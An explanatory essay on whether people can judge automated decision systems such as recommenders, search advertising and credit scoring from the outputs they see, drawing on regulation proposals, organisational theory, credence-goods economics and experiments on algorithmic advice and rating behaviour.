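# Whether people can judge automated decision systems from the outputs they see

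## The claim that visible outputs let people judge a system

An automated decision system is software that scores, sorts, recommends or decides, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Shops use these systems to suggest products, search engines to rank pages, banks to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers to screen job applications. The data subject is the person whose data the system processes and whom the decision is for or about. Data subjects see some of the system's outputs, such as a list of songs, a price or a refusal. It matters to regulators whether data subjects can tell from these outputs if the system serves their interests, because inspecting software is expensive and there is less need for it if users notice poor service and switch to a competitor.

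Krafft, Zweig and König (2020) claimed in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* that people can judge a system directly when its output is a matter of taste. They contrasted such systems with those whose proper aim is hard to decide or to express in measurable terms. The researchers, two computer scientists and a social scientist at Kaiserslautern in Germany, mainly wanted to work out how much regulation each kind of system needs, and the claim about taste helps to justify leaving some systems unregulated.

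### What the system does, and for whom

Krafft and colleagues describe the core of an automated decision system as a calculation that turns information about a person and their behaviour into a single number. The number can be a score, such as the risk that a borrower defaults, or stand for a category, such as a type of shopper. In older "expert systems", people wrote the rules by hand. Machine learning uses one algorithm to infer rules from past data and a second, simpler one to apply them to new cases. An advertising system, for example, learns from records of which recommended products people went on to buy. The data subject sees only the output, and the system may not have learned to predict what they care about. The advertising system predicts whether they will buy a product, while they may care whether they will be glad they bought it.

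Some systems decide for the data subject. News feeds, search engines, voice assistants and dating apps carry out a task the user has asked for, and the user expects the result to fit their own goals. Other systems, such as those used for credit scoring, tax fraud detection, personalised pricing and screening job applicants, make decisions about a data subject who never asked for them. Some systems do both. A medical diagnosis tool performs a task for its user by classifying the user, and a feed that profiles its readers makes implicit decisions about them while it sorts their news.

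A person who asked for something can compare the result with what they wanted, but a refused borrower cannot judge the decision this way, because wanting a loan is no evidence of being able to repay it. Krafft and colleagues accept that nobody in this position can count on a favourable decision. The borrower can, however, legitimately expect a decision that does not depend on, for example, gender or ethnicity.

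### The data subject as principal

Economists and political scientists study delegation with the principal-agent model. A principal relies on an agent to act in the principal's interest, but the agent has interests of its own and knows more than the principal does about what it is doing. In the standard examples the principal is an organisation, such as a firm that hires managers or a parliament that oversees a bureaucracy. One could also apply the model to software, where the principal might be a police force that asks whether its prediction tool makes the public safer.

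Krafft and colleagues put the data subject in the principal's place instead. This is fairly natural for the user of a feed, who has agreed to terms and conditions and expects a service in return. It needs a further argument for the refused borrower, who delegated nothing to anybody. For that case, they use the idea of an "external principal" from Kerwer's work on credit rating agencies. An external principal has legitimate expectations about how an agent behaves, and so has grounds to hold it to account even without a contract.

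Strictly speaking, the agent is the software together with the people who commission, design and run it. Krafft and colleagues call the system itself the agent for short, partly because a system can learn unintended rules from data. Whether software really counts as an agent matters little here, because a bias is just as hard for the data subject to see whether or not somebody put it there.

Three gaps in information separate the data subject from the system:

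- Hidden qualities are facts about what the system is like. It may be bad at its job, or good at a job that the data subject would not have chosen.
- Hidden knowledge covers the parameters behind a decision and the profile of the person, which a provider can use to arrange that person's choices without their noticing.
- Hidden action is what the system does out of sight. It runs in the background, at a speed and scale that no user can follow.

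When the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the agent knows more, the principal risks agency loss, which is the gap between what the agent does and what it would do if it met the principal's legitimate expectations. Agency loss is different from dissatisfaction, though the two are easy to confuse. A user may be satisfied despite a large agency loss, and an applicant turned down by a fair and competent system has suffered none, even if they are disappointed.

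### From agency loss to five classes of risk

Krafft and colleagues rate a system by the harm its decisions could do and by the scope it leaves for agency loss. They use scope rather than probability because the probabilities may be unknown. They count only the avoidable bad decisions that come with agency loss as harm, since any decision-maker makes some errors. A marginal harm counts for more when it affects many people, and some collective harms cannot be reduced to effects on individuals.

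Four factors widen the scope. Data subjects may have no real choice of system, as with a near-monopoly or a state-run system. They may be unable to judge from the outputs they see how well the system meets their preferences. The system may be complex enough to learn in ways nobody foresaw. It may also run fully automatically, with no human reviewing its decisions.

Evaluability, the factor about judging outputs, was added to the scheme later. Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, had drawn a similar risk chart, but its second axis was how easily a person could get a second evaluation after a wrong decision, from another provider or from a human official. In that report, a shopper who gets a few suggestions that don't match their taste notices the mistake and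 moves on. The 2020 paper treats this noticing, which the earlier report more or less assumed, as a condition that may or may not hold.

Harm and scope together place a system in one of five classes.

| Class | Possible harm and scope for agency loss | Example | What the class calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible harm; agency loss highly unlikely | Matching clothes to a customer's taste | Market accountability |
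| 1 | Negligible harm per decision, which adds up over many; some scope | Placing advertisements in a search engine | Outcome accountability |
| 2 | Significant harm to individuals or groups; notable scope | Selecting job applicants | Objective-based accountability |
| 3 | Severe harm from single decisions; notable scope | Detecting breast cancer in scans | Process accountability |
| 4 | Intolerable harm; considerable scope | Lethal autonomous weapons, a contested case | No use of such systems |

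Market accountability relies only on users' ability to switch to a competitor and requires no disclosure. Under outcome accountability, the provider also gives general information about how the system works, and outsiders test its overall performance by recording which inputs lead to which outputs, without looking inside. Under objective-based accountability, inspectors examine the training data and the statistical model, or use software verification, to establish that the system pursues its intended goal. Krafft and colleagues point out that this is hardly possible with human decision-makers, whose real motives can't be inspected. Process accountability opens the system's whole construction to audit. In its most demanding form, an auditor can trace and perhaps reproduce a single decision.

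The boundaries between classes are blurry, and a system's class depends more on how it is used than on its code. Krafft and Zweig give the example of a recommender that picks clothing advertisements. Its bad picks do almost no harm, but the same method becomes dangerous when it recommends untested medical treatments to vulnerable people.

Other German proposals are similar. The government's Data Ethics Commission suggested five levels in October 2019, with a full or partial ban at the top, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel rate systems by possible harm and by how much room for action the individual has, in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*. Room for action differs from the ability to judge, though, because a person who is free to leave a bad service will stay if nothing shows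 them that it is bad.

### The argument for leaving some systems to the market

In class 0 nearly everything rests on the user. The example that Krafft and colleagues give is a service that sends a box of clothes, from which the customer keeps what they like and returns the rest at little or no cost. They do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes apart into five premises and a conclusion:

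1. The person perceives the output.
2. The person has a clear standard, a measure of good performance, to judge it against.
3. From the output and the standard, the person can tell whether the system serves their interests.
4. The person can switch to a competitor, and providers compete for people who might.
5. The harm that the system could do is negligible.

Conclusion: market accountability is enough, and the system needs no special transparency or scrutiny.

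The sections that follow test these premises. Krafft and colleagues themselves contrast the clothes example with cases where it is hard to determine which goals would serve a person and to turn those goals into something that one can measure or set as a parameter. In those cases, premise 2 is in doubt from the start.

Premise 3 needs its own defence even where the first two hold. A customer may see every item in the box and know exactly what they like, yet have no idea whether the provider steered them towards more expensive clothes than it offered to other people. Krafft and Zweig partly concede this. They exempt class 0 from permanent monitoring, but they want a test after the fact if somebody suspects that a system advertises markedly more expensive goods to one group. That test compares average prices across groups, which no single customer could do. The 2020 paper also cites Lanzing's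 related argument that personalised influence can interfere with people's freedom to act on their own reasons. Users may be happy with the service even when this happens. Neither point seems fatal for clothes, where little is at stake, but both show that people can like the output without being well served by the system.

Premise 5 is also harder to check than it looks. Krafft and Zweig give the example of airline seating software. In a survey of passengers, 35% of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra for seats together sat apart from their companions, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. This seemed only an annoyance until a study by the Royal Aeronautical Society considered emergencies, when separated families slow the evacuation because they move towards each other, sometimes against the flow. A passenger could have noticed being separated, but could not have seen the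 wider pattern or the danger from that alone.

### Search advertising: an output without a standard

The class 1 example from Krafft and colleagues shows premise 2 failing. A search engine provider could favour its own products when placing advertisements on results pages. Any one advertisement does its viewer almost no harm, but over many searches the bias would distort competition and leave people worse off. The user sees the advertisement, so premise 1 holds for a single page, but users do not know what unbiased placement would look like over many searches. Suppose someone searches for a laptop and finds Google's Chromebook at the top. They have learned almost nothing about bias, because an unbiased system would also show a Chromebook some of the time. To detect bias, they would need to know how often the Chromebook appears and how often an unbiased system would show it.

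In December 2016 the advertising data firm Semrush, working for the *Wall Street Journal*, looked at 1,000 results pages for each of 25 search terms. The BBC's *Google placed its own ads first, study claims* reports that advertisements for products of Google and its sister companies held 91% of the top slots, and that for "laptop" a Chromebook advertisement came first on all 1,000 pages. In 43% of the searches, such advertisements filled the top two slots, Fortune (2017) reported. The newspaper showed Google the analysis on 15 December. A week later the share of searches with Google or Nest advertisements on top had fallen to 19%, according to MediaPost's *Google, Alphabet-Related Ads Rank Higher Than Advertisers' In Search*.

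The count revealed a pattern that no individual user could have seen, but it did not settle whether the placement was biased. Google replied that it excluded its own bids when calculating what other advertisers paid, and that it held itself to stricter rules than its customers. Daniel Knapp, an analyst at the research firm IHS, told the BBC that Google might simply have been willing to pay more or have had better data for targeting, and that the method might be flawed. The 91% figure does not show which account is right. The drop to 19% suggests that the placement could change quickly once an outsider had measured it, but it does not show which share, if either, a neutral auction would have produced. Ordinary users therefore had neither the count nor a baseline to compare it with, and the newspaper still had no baseline after collecting 25,000 pages.

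The same difficulty arises with personalised search results. The activist Eli Pariser made the "filter bubble" famous with screenshots from two friends who had searched Google for "Egypt" and received different results. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) measured how much Google personalised results, with the help of more than 1,500 volunteers. A browser plug-in searched for 16 German parties and politicians every four hours during the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017, and the study used more than eight million records. Krafft and Zweig summarise the result as little or no personalisation, which was one of their reasons for putting Google's search engine in class 1. The volunteers were self-selected, so the sample may not be representative, but it is far better evidence than two screenshots.

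Premise 4 is also harder to defend for search, since a person who suspects bias has few other search engines to switch to. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (July 2026) set out binding measures to give rival search engines data that only Google can collect at scale.

A week later the Commission applied a legal standard of the kind that users lack. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, requires equal treatment of similar services. The Commission fined Google €460 million for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominence in search results than similar services from other companies (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Its finding did not depend on any user having noticed the difference. PPC Land,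 a trade publication that went through the 153-page decision, reports that the Commission worked out the purpose of each service from its functions, declined to rely on surveys of what users think they are doing, and held that it had no duty to investigate harm.

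## What a person must see to judge performance

Much of Krafft and colleagues' argument depends on whether data subjects can judge a system from "perceivable outputs", but where they explain market accountability, they write of "directly perceptible outcomes". An output is what the system delivers, and an outcome is what later happens to the person because of it. A route planner's output is a route, which the driver sees at once. The outcome is the arrival time, which the driver learns only at the end of the trip and which depends on the traffic as well as the route. Even then, the driver doesn't know how long another route would have taken.

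So "perceivable" stands for several conditions, and some can hold while others fail. Apart from a standard, a person who judges a system from their own experience may need all of the following:

1. They notice that the system has made a decision. An employment office can use software to choose which unemployed people to offer training. Someone who gets no offer may never find out that there was one to be had.
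2. They see the output. When a diagnostic tool marks a scan as suspicious, the radiologist sees the mark, but the patient may hear only the radiologist's conclusion. The patient then can't tell whether the radiologist followed the tool or overruled it.
3. They learn the outcome. If the tool marks the scan as clear, the patient may wait years to find out whether it missed a tumour.
4. They can attribute the outcome to the system. A wisdom tooth may hurt even though it was perfectly healthy at the last check-up, as *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist neglected anything.
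5. They know the counterfactual, which is what they would have received from another system, or as another person. Brake shoes that a garage replaces too early work just as well as ones that it replaces on time. The driver has good brakes either way and can't tell that an honest garage would have left the old ones in.
6. They see enough cases. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, because one such day in five should be dry.

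Not every judgement needs all six conditions. A customer only has to see a shirt to decide whether they like it. They need the counterfactual to decide whether a rival service would have sent a better one, and they need to see many shirts to decide whether the service is reliable. The conditions also matter less when a system fails badly. A driver whose route planner directs them into a river doesn't need a comparison or a second case to recognise the failure. This suggests that users on their own will catch gross failures much more easily than mediocre performance, which can still be profitable for a provider.

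Others can provide the information a person lacks, but often only some of it. For example, the *Wall Street Journal*'s count of search advertisements covered many cases but did not show what would have happened otherwise.

### How organisations handle work they cannot measure

Researchers studied this problem in organisations long before anyone studied it in software. A manager, like a data subject, depends on work that they can only partly observe. In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson (1989) sorted American government agencies by what their managers can see. He uses "output" for the daily work of staff, such as patrolling a street, and "outcome" for its effect on the world, such as a fall in crime.

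| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers cannot observe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can observe the work | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| Managers cannot observe the work | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a police force or a school system |

The classification also applies to data subjects, except that they rarely see any of the work, because the calculation is hidden from them. The two types in the bottom row, craft and coping agencies, therefore matter most for them. A route planner is like a craft agency, because the driver can't follow the calculation but can see whether they arrive early or late. For a refused borrower, a credit scoring system is more like a coping agency. The borrower can't see the calculation and will never learn whether they would have repaid the loan, because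 they didn't get it.

Wilson also observed that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has gone up, but can easily lose them if somebody makes a persuasive case that officers beat a prisoner or ignored a call for help. Heads of schools rarely suffer for falling reading scores, but may well suffer for a controversial textbook or for rudeness to parents. *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013), a blog post that quotes the passage, concludes that people fall back on judging procedure when goals are uncertain. Procedure matters in its own right, but a police force can treat everyone correctly and do little about crime, and a bank's software can reply quickly and politely with a badly calculated refusal.

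Ten years before Wilson's book, Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, had argued that the right form of control depends on what an organisation can measure. It can measure output (here, the results of the work) or it can watch behaviour, and watching behaviour only helps if somebody knows which behaviour leads to good results. Ouchi gives four examples:

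- In a tin can plant, the managers know exactly which steps produce a proper can. If they watch the machines and the workers, they don't even need to look at the cans.
- In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down rules for buying the right dresses. But the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and stock turnover, and how far the shop had to mark down the leftovers.
- The Apollo programme could do both. Its engineers could specify every step, and everyone could see whether the capsule came back. Because a single failure would have cost so much, the programme had hundreds of controllers monitor the steps.
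- In a research laboratory, neither works. No rules guarantee a discovery, and it may take up to fifty years for people to appreciate one. The laboratory picks scientists whose training has already given them the right values, and relies on customs such as seminars and publication. Ouchi calls this "clan" control.

Krafft and colleagues recommend market accountability for systems that choose clothes. This resembles Ouchi's boutique example, since users judge the clothes that arrive and ignore how the system chose them. But the boutique owner can judge a buyer by output partly because the owner averages over a whole stock of dresses, while a customer sees only the few that come in the box. The Apollo example shows a different limit, since the output was perfectly clear but would have come too late to be of use. The same is true for a patient who finds out that a scan was wrongly reported as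 clear only when a tumour is discovered later.

Ouchi also shows why control through markets is attractive when it works. At one company's parts division, 22 people in the purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse needed about 1,400 people, including about 150 managers, to store the items and fill orders. Purchasing needed so few people because they asked three or four manufacturers to quote a price for each item and relied on competition to produce a fair one, so they did not have to find out whether a supplier's factory was efficient. In the warehouse, foremen had to watch the staff at work, because most tasks had no market price and there was no easy way to tell how well a worker had done them.

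Each purchaser could therefore compare several offers for the same item side by side, which most data subjects cannot do. Purchasers could also sample the goods on delivery, and they knew how reliable each supplier had been. Ouchi's later article, *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980), states more generally that markets are efficient when performance is not ambiguous, even if the two sides want quite different things. This supports leaving a clothes service to the market only to the extent that customers can tell good service from bad, however many competitors there are.

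### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists have terms for the same problem from the buyer's side. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase", so the buyer has to take them more or less on trust.

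One service can have all three kinds of quality. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, give the example of a restaurant. A guest can see the price of a dish before ordering and judge its taste by eating it, but even then can't verify that the ingredients were organic. The same is true of the box of clothes. The customer can check the price and fit before deciding what to keep, and learns after a few washes whether the trousers hold their shape. Whether the software steered the customer towards higher-margin items is a credence quality.

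*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Wine is surely as much a matter of taste as clothes are, but nobody can judge a bottle without opening it. So the clothes service is easy to judge partly because customers can inspect the clothes at home and send them back. This advantage depends on the terms of sale, and it would disappear if returns were expensive, even if customers' taste stayed the same.

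Credence qualities can arise for different reasons. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, follow other economists in separating services such as medicine and car repair from products such as organic or fairly traded food. A patient or driver doesn't know what they needed, so they can't tell how a different treatment or repair would have turned out. A person who buys organic carrots knows what they wanted but can't see or taste whether they got it. An automated system can have both problems. A borrower may not know which loan would suit them, and may also be unable to see whether the lender's software used their postcode. These categories are useful even without the economic theory of when competition keeps sellers of such services honest, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*.

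Search, experience and credence goods are points on a scale, and it is hard to say where a given product belongs. Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan (2010), in *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?*, compared four surveys in which students had rated goods and services. Two used the same rating scale, one for 48 goods and services and the other for 42 services. The students rated hardly anything as strongly credence, and placed only social work, psychotherapy and flu vaccination about midway between experience and credence. Nakayama and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to admit that a product has qualities they can't know.

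If that is right, asking users whether they can judge a system is an unreliable way to find out. The students reported what they thought they could evaluate, and the surveys did not test whether they could. A driver may feel sure they can judge a mechanic by how the car runs afterwards and still pay for brake shoes they didn't need.

People can share what they know in reviews, which give a reader many more cases than they could collect alone. But more reviews of a doctor don't help if none of the reviewers could tell whether their diagnosis was right. Lantzy and colleagues looked at 158 Yelp reviews of doctors, mechanics, hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners around Washington, DC. Reviews of the doctors and mechanics, whose most important qualities are credence qualities, contained more unsupported claims than the other reviews did. A patient can report that the doctor was three minutes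 early, but has no similar fact to offer about the doctor's medical knowledge. In an experiment, readers also found claims about credence qualities less credible than claims about experience qualities.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose that a person can do everything else. They notice each decision, see the output, learn the outcome and know that the system caused it. They have two tools to compare, one of which succeeds 80% of the time and the other 70%. How often must they use each to tell which is better? Statisticians have a standard formula for comparing two success rates, p1 and p2:

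n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here n is the number of uses of each tool. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between two equally good tools to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For these two tools, the first factor is 7.84, the square bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is about 290, or 580 uses in total.

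The number of times a person must use two tools to tell which is better depends mostly on the difference between their success rates. If one tool succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, 17 uses of each are enough. If the rates are 80% and 75%, the person needs about 1,090 uses of each.

A listener who gets one playlist a day, alternates between two music services, and counts each playlist as a success or a failure would need 580 days, or a little over 19 months, to collect 580 cases. Judging 20 individual songs a day instead would take about a month, but songs from the same playlist are not really independent cases. A borrower who took out a new mortgage every five years, using one of two advice tools each time, would need 2,900 years.

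A listener choosing a music service can act on weaker evidence than a clinical trial would require, because they lose very little by switching for no good reason. If they try each tool ten times, keep the one that did better, and toss a coin if there is a tie, they will end up with the better tool about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That may be good enough for playlists. The borrower can't make even this comparison. If they have one of the two tools and don't know which, a single success should raise their confidence that it is the better one from 50% to about 53%, and a single failure should instead lower it to 40%.

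The calculation also holds only if the tools stay the same throughout, but providers often update their software. A listener who reaches a verdict after 19 months may have judged a version that has since been replaced.

### An experiment with an algorithm that undercounts

People should need to see fewer cases to notice an error when a system makes it every time. Biermann and colleagues tested whether people notice such an error. In December 2021 they recruited 1,565 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw an image with between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed, and guessed the number. They then saw the same image with an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They did this for 16 rounds, with a new image each time, and earned more the closer both guesses were to the true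 number.

The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled the result up to the whole image. It always sampled from the edges, where there were fewer dots than in the middle, so it undercounted. The main comparison covered 1,263 participants in four groups. One group received only the advice. A second also received an explanation of the method, with the sampled areas drawn on the image, but the explanation did not say outright that the estimate would be too low. A third learned the true number after each round, and a fourth received both the explanation and the true number.

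Biermann and colleagues measured distances on a logarithmic scale. Zero is an exact match, and 0.69 means a guess was too high or too low by a factor of two.

| What participants received | Participants | Average distance from the advice | Average distance from the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 324 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Advice and explanation | 314 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Advice and true number | 312 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
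| Advice, explanation and true number | 313 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The explanation and the true number each made people rely less on the advice, but only the true number improved their estimates, and it improved them a lot. People given both moved furthest from the advice, but their estimates were not significantly better than those of the group with advice alone (the two scores were 0.79 and 0.90).

On these figures, the explanation did harm. Biermann and colleagues hesitate to conclude this because some participants, especially in the groups with the explanation, entered absurdly low guesses such as zero. When the researchers excluded all guesses below 100, the harm shrank but did not quite disappear. They therefore conclude only that the explanation did not help and may have hurt. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), stated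 without qualification that the explanation made performance worse.

Biermann and colleagues think the explanation failed to help because it let people detect the bias but not correct it. A participant who realises that the estimate is too low still has to come up with a better number, and the explanation doesn't contain one. Participants could have treated the estimate as a minimum and gone higher, but there is no sign in the data that they did. This matters for regulation, which often relies on explanations. Biermann and colleagues point out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed training and explanation among the ways to help people oversee a system, but not feedback on results.

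Of the six conditions, the group with advice alone mainly lacked the outcome. They knew they were getting advice, saw it in 16 cases, and could compare it with the guess they had just made. In all 16 rounds, their revised guesses were on average closer to the advice than their first guesses had been, and they never learned to disregard it. A few did notice the problem. One wrote afterwards that the algorithm "consistently underestimated the number of dots", but another thought it was overestimating.

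The 2022 version concluded from this that people could not verify the algorithm's quality, and that algorithmic advice therefore has traits of a credence good. The 2025 version moves the argument to an appendix and puts less weight on it. That seems right, because in 14 of the 16 rounds the algorithm came closer to the truth than this group's first guesses did on average. Someone who knew the advice was too low might still have done better by relying on it than on their own guesses. The group's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they misjudged the algorithm.

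The benefit of seeing the true number also has more than one possible explanation. The number showed participants how good the algorithm was and how good they were themselves, and it gave them a starting point for the next image. A person who has just learned that an image held 2,000 dots can ask whether the next one looks fuller or emptier, and ignore the algorithm altogether. Biermann and colleagues say they would need another group, with true numbers but no advice, to separate these effects. The experiment therefore shows that learning the true numbers helped people make better estimates, but not how much of the improvement came from judging the algorithm better.

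The remaining 302 participants, who received both the explanation and the true numbers, faced an algorithm whose quality varied. In odd rounds the dots clustered in the middle as before, and in even rounds they were spread evenly, which made samples from the edges representative and the advice accurate. Participants followed the advice more closely when it was good, and in the bad rounds they trusted it no more than people who had only seen it do badly. Earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Biermann and colleagues say the results differ because their own participants could understand why the algorithm went wrong.

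This result gives the most support to the idea that people can judge such systems for themselves. But the participants knew the method, learned the right answer within moments, and could see from the image whether the dots were clustered or spread out. A patient can't tell from their own scan whether it is the type that the software tends to misread.

Biermann and colleagues warn against generalising from one task. They trust the differences between their groups more than the level of reliance on advice in any one group, because reliance depends heavily on the task. They expect their findings to apply best where neither the person nor the algorithm is obviously better, and note that people may behave differently when the task is more subjective than counting dots.

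## Taste: when the person's own reaction is the standard

The strongest case for letting people judge a system themselves is a system that chooses a box of clothes for customers, who keep only what they like. Krafft and colleagues call evaluating such a system "straightforward".

Suppose the customer finds a green jumper in the box. They can try it on and learn within minutes whether they like wearing it, without comparing it with anything or seeing further cases. If they don't like it, perhaps because it itches, the choice of jumper is almost the only thing that could be at fault.

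When a customer decides whether they like a jumper, their reaction is both the evidence and the standard, so nobody else is in a better position to judge. A stylist can tell them that green suits them, but can't prove them wrong about disliking the jumper. By contrast, a patient who feels sure that they are healthy may be wrong, and a doctor may be able to prove it.

Returns also give the provider better data. If a system learns only from purchases, a shirt its owner loves counts the same as one its owner regrets. Free returns remove many of the regretted shirts from the record, but not all, because some people keep a shirt only because they missed the return deadline. Greene and Shmueli (2020) make the general point in *Beyond Our Behavior* that patterns in logged behaviour may reflect a platform's design more than people's preferences.

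### Qualities that need no comparison

A customer can feel that a jumper itches without touching another one, but may not know whether the wool is of a good grade. Psychologists call this a difference in "evaluability", which is how well a person can judge a single attribute, such as softness or size, when they see one option on its own. This is narrower than the question of whether a whole system serves someone's interests, but it helps answer that question.

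Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered $24 for the one that looked new and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the one that looked new and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many. A later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), found the same kind of reversal in many studies.

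Hsee and Zhang extended the idea in *General Evaluability Theory* (2010). According to Lu and Hsee's *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (2018), evaluability in this theory depends jointly on whether people see the options side by side, how much they know about the attribute, and whether their preference is inherent or learned. Knowledge can replace a comparison. For example, the staff of an electronics shop can probably judge the size of a very large television on its own, though most shoppers can't.

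Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, call a preference inherent if it formed early in human evolution, like the preference for a warm room over a cold one. People have a stable internal scale for such things. They have no such scale for learned preferences, such as the preference for real diamonds over synthetic ones, so they compare what they have with what others have.

Hsee and three colleagues tested this by phoning residents of 31 Chinese cities in winter. They asked how warm the room was, how much the person's jewellery was worth, and how happy the person was with each. Within a city, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with their jewellery. Between cities, only temperature made a difference. People in Shanghai had jewellery worth more than twice as much as people in Wuhan did, but their average happiness with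 it was almost the same, at 4.74 against 4.65, according to Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?*

Taste in clothes involves both kinds of preference. Preferences about warmth and itching are similar to those about room temperature. Preferences about style are closer to those about jewellery, and Tu and Hsee's examples of learned preferences include designer handbags and Crocs. A customer can still judge style without a second box to compare, because they have spent years looking at what other people wear. The clothes example works well for Krafft and colleagues partly because clothes are so familiar. Someone who orders their first box of natural wine also has only their taste to go by, but has much less to compare the wine with.

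A recommender's success rate, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is hard to judge without a comparison. Most people have no sense of whether eight good songs out of ten is a lot, because they have probably used only one or two music services and hear only one service at a time. If the theory is right, they should be much better at judging songs than at judging services.

Comparing two services side by side would help, but it can mislead people in a different way. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose by comparing options and then live with only one of them. A shopper may pay much more for the larger of two televisions and then never notice the extra size at home, without the smaller one beside it. Similarly, a listener who compares two playlists may choose the more varied one and later find that they didn't care about variety.

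### How far people agree with themselves

If people's reactions are the standard, it matters how stable those reactions are. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked 118 people to rate 100 films three times on a five-star scale. People's ratings of the same film differed between rounds by a root mean square of 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on how they made the comparison. The root mean square is a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight. People were more consistent about films they loved or hated than about films they rated in the middle of the scale.

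*Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) reports similar inconsistency in an experiment where people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same answer, about half used two different answers, and 15% used three or more. The researchers then used the ratings to score how well three recommender systems predicted people's answers, and the scores varied with the ratings. Noisy ratings can therefore mislead a researcher who has many people's answers, as well as a user who has only their own.

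Inconsistent judgements matter little when a person is deciding whether to keep a jumper, but they make it much harder to compare services. With perfectly reliable judgements, a person needs about 290 picks from each of two services to tell a success rate of 80% from one of 70%. If they misjudge one pick in ten at random, they will count some picks they like as failures and some they dislike as successes. The better service will then seem to succeed 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the worse one 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The difference shrinks from ten percentage points to eight, so they need about 510 picks from each service. If they misjudge one pick in five, they need about 990.

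### Ratings that follow the system's prediction

Many recommenders display a prediction, such as "you will give this film four stars", and the prediction may affect the person's judgement. Unlike random errors, any bias this introduces does not cancel out over many cases.

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments on the film recommendation site MovieLens. In one, users re-rated films while the site showed them predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had manipulated. Users tended to move their ratings towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate.

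That experiment leaves open whether the predictions affected people's enjoyment or only their memory of it, because the users had seen the films some time before. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) addressed this in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In two laboratory experiments, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and a third experiment used jokes. Ratings still moved towards the system's prediction, and they moved more when the researchers shifted the prediction further up or down. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were doing more than repeating the number they had just seen.

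These results have two possible explanations. A high prediction may put people in a good mood and make them enjoy the programme more, in which case the rating is accurate. Or people may enjoy the programme no more than before but report a higher number, in which case the rating has become worse evidence about the system. The experiments measured only ratings, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a service that displays inflated predictions would get better ratings than a rival that picks equally good programmes and predicts honestly.

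Cosley and colleagues also found that people could detect systems that manipulated predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, said that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. The finding supports self-judgement, because users noticed the manipulation without access to the software. Self-judgement probably works best against large distortions. If a service inflated every prediction by a tenth of a star, the inflation would be much smaller than the ordinary inconsistency in people's own ratings.

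### Defending a choice that one did not make

People can even fail to notice that they have been given the option they rejected. For *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stall in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams, or smelled two teas, and said which they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to try their favourite again and explain their choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the two options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

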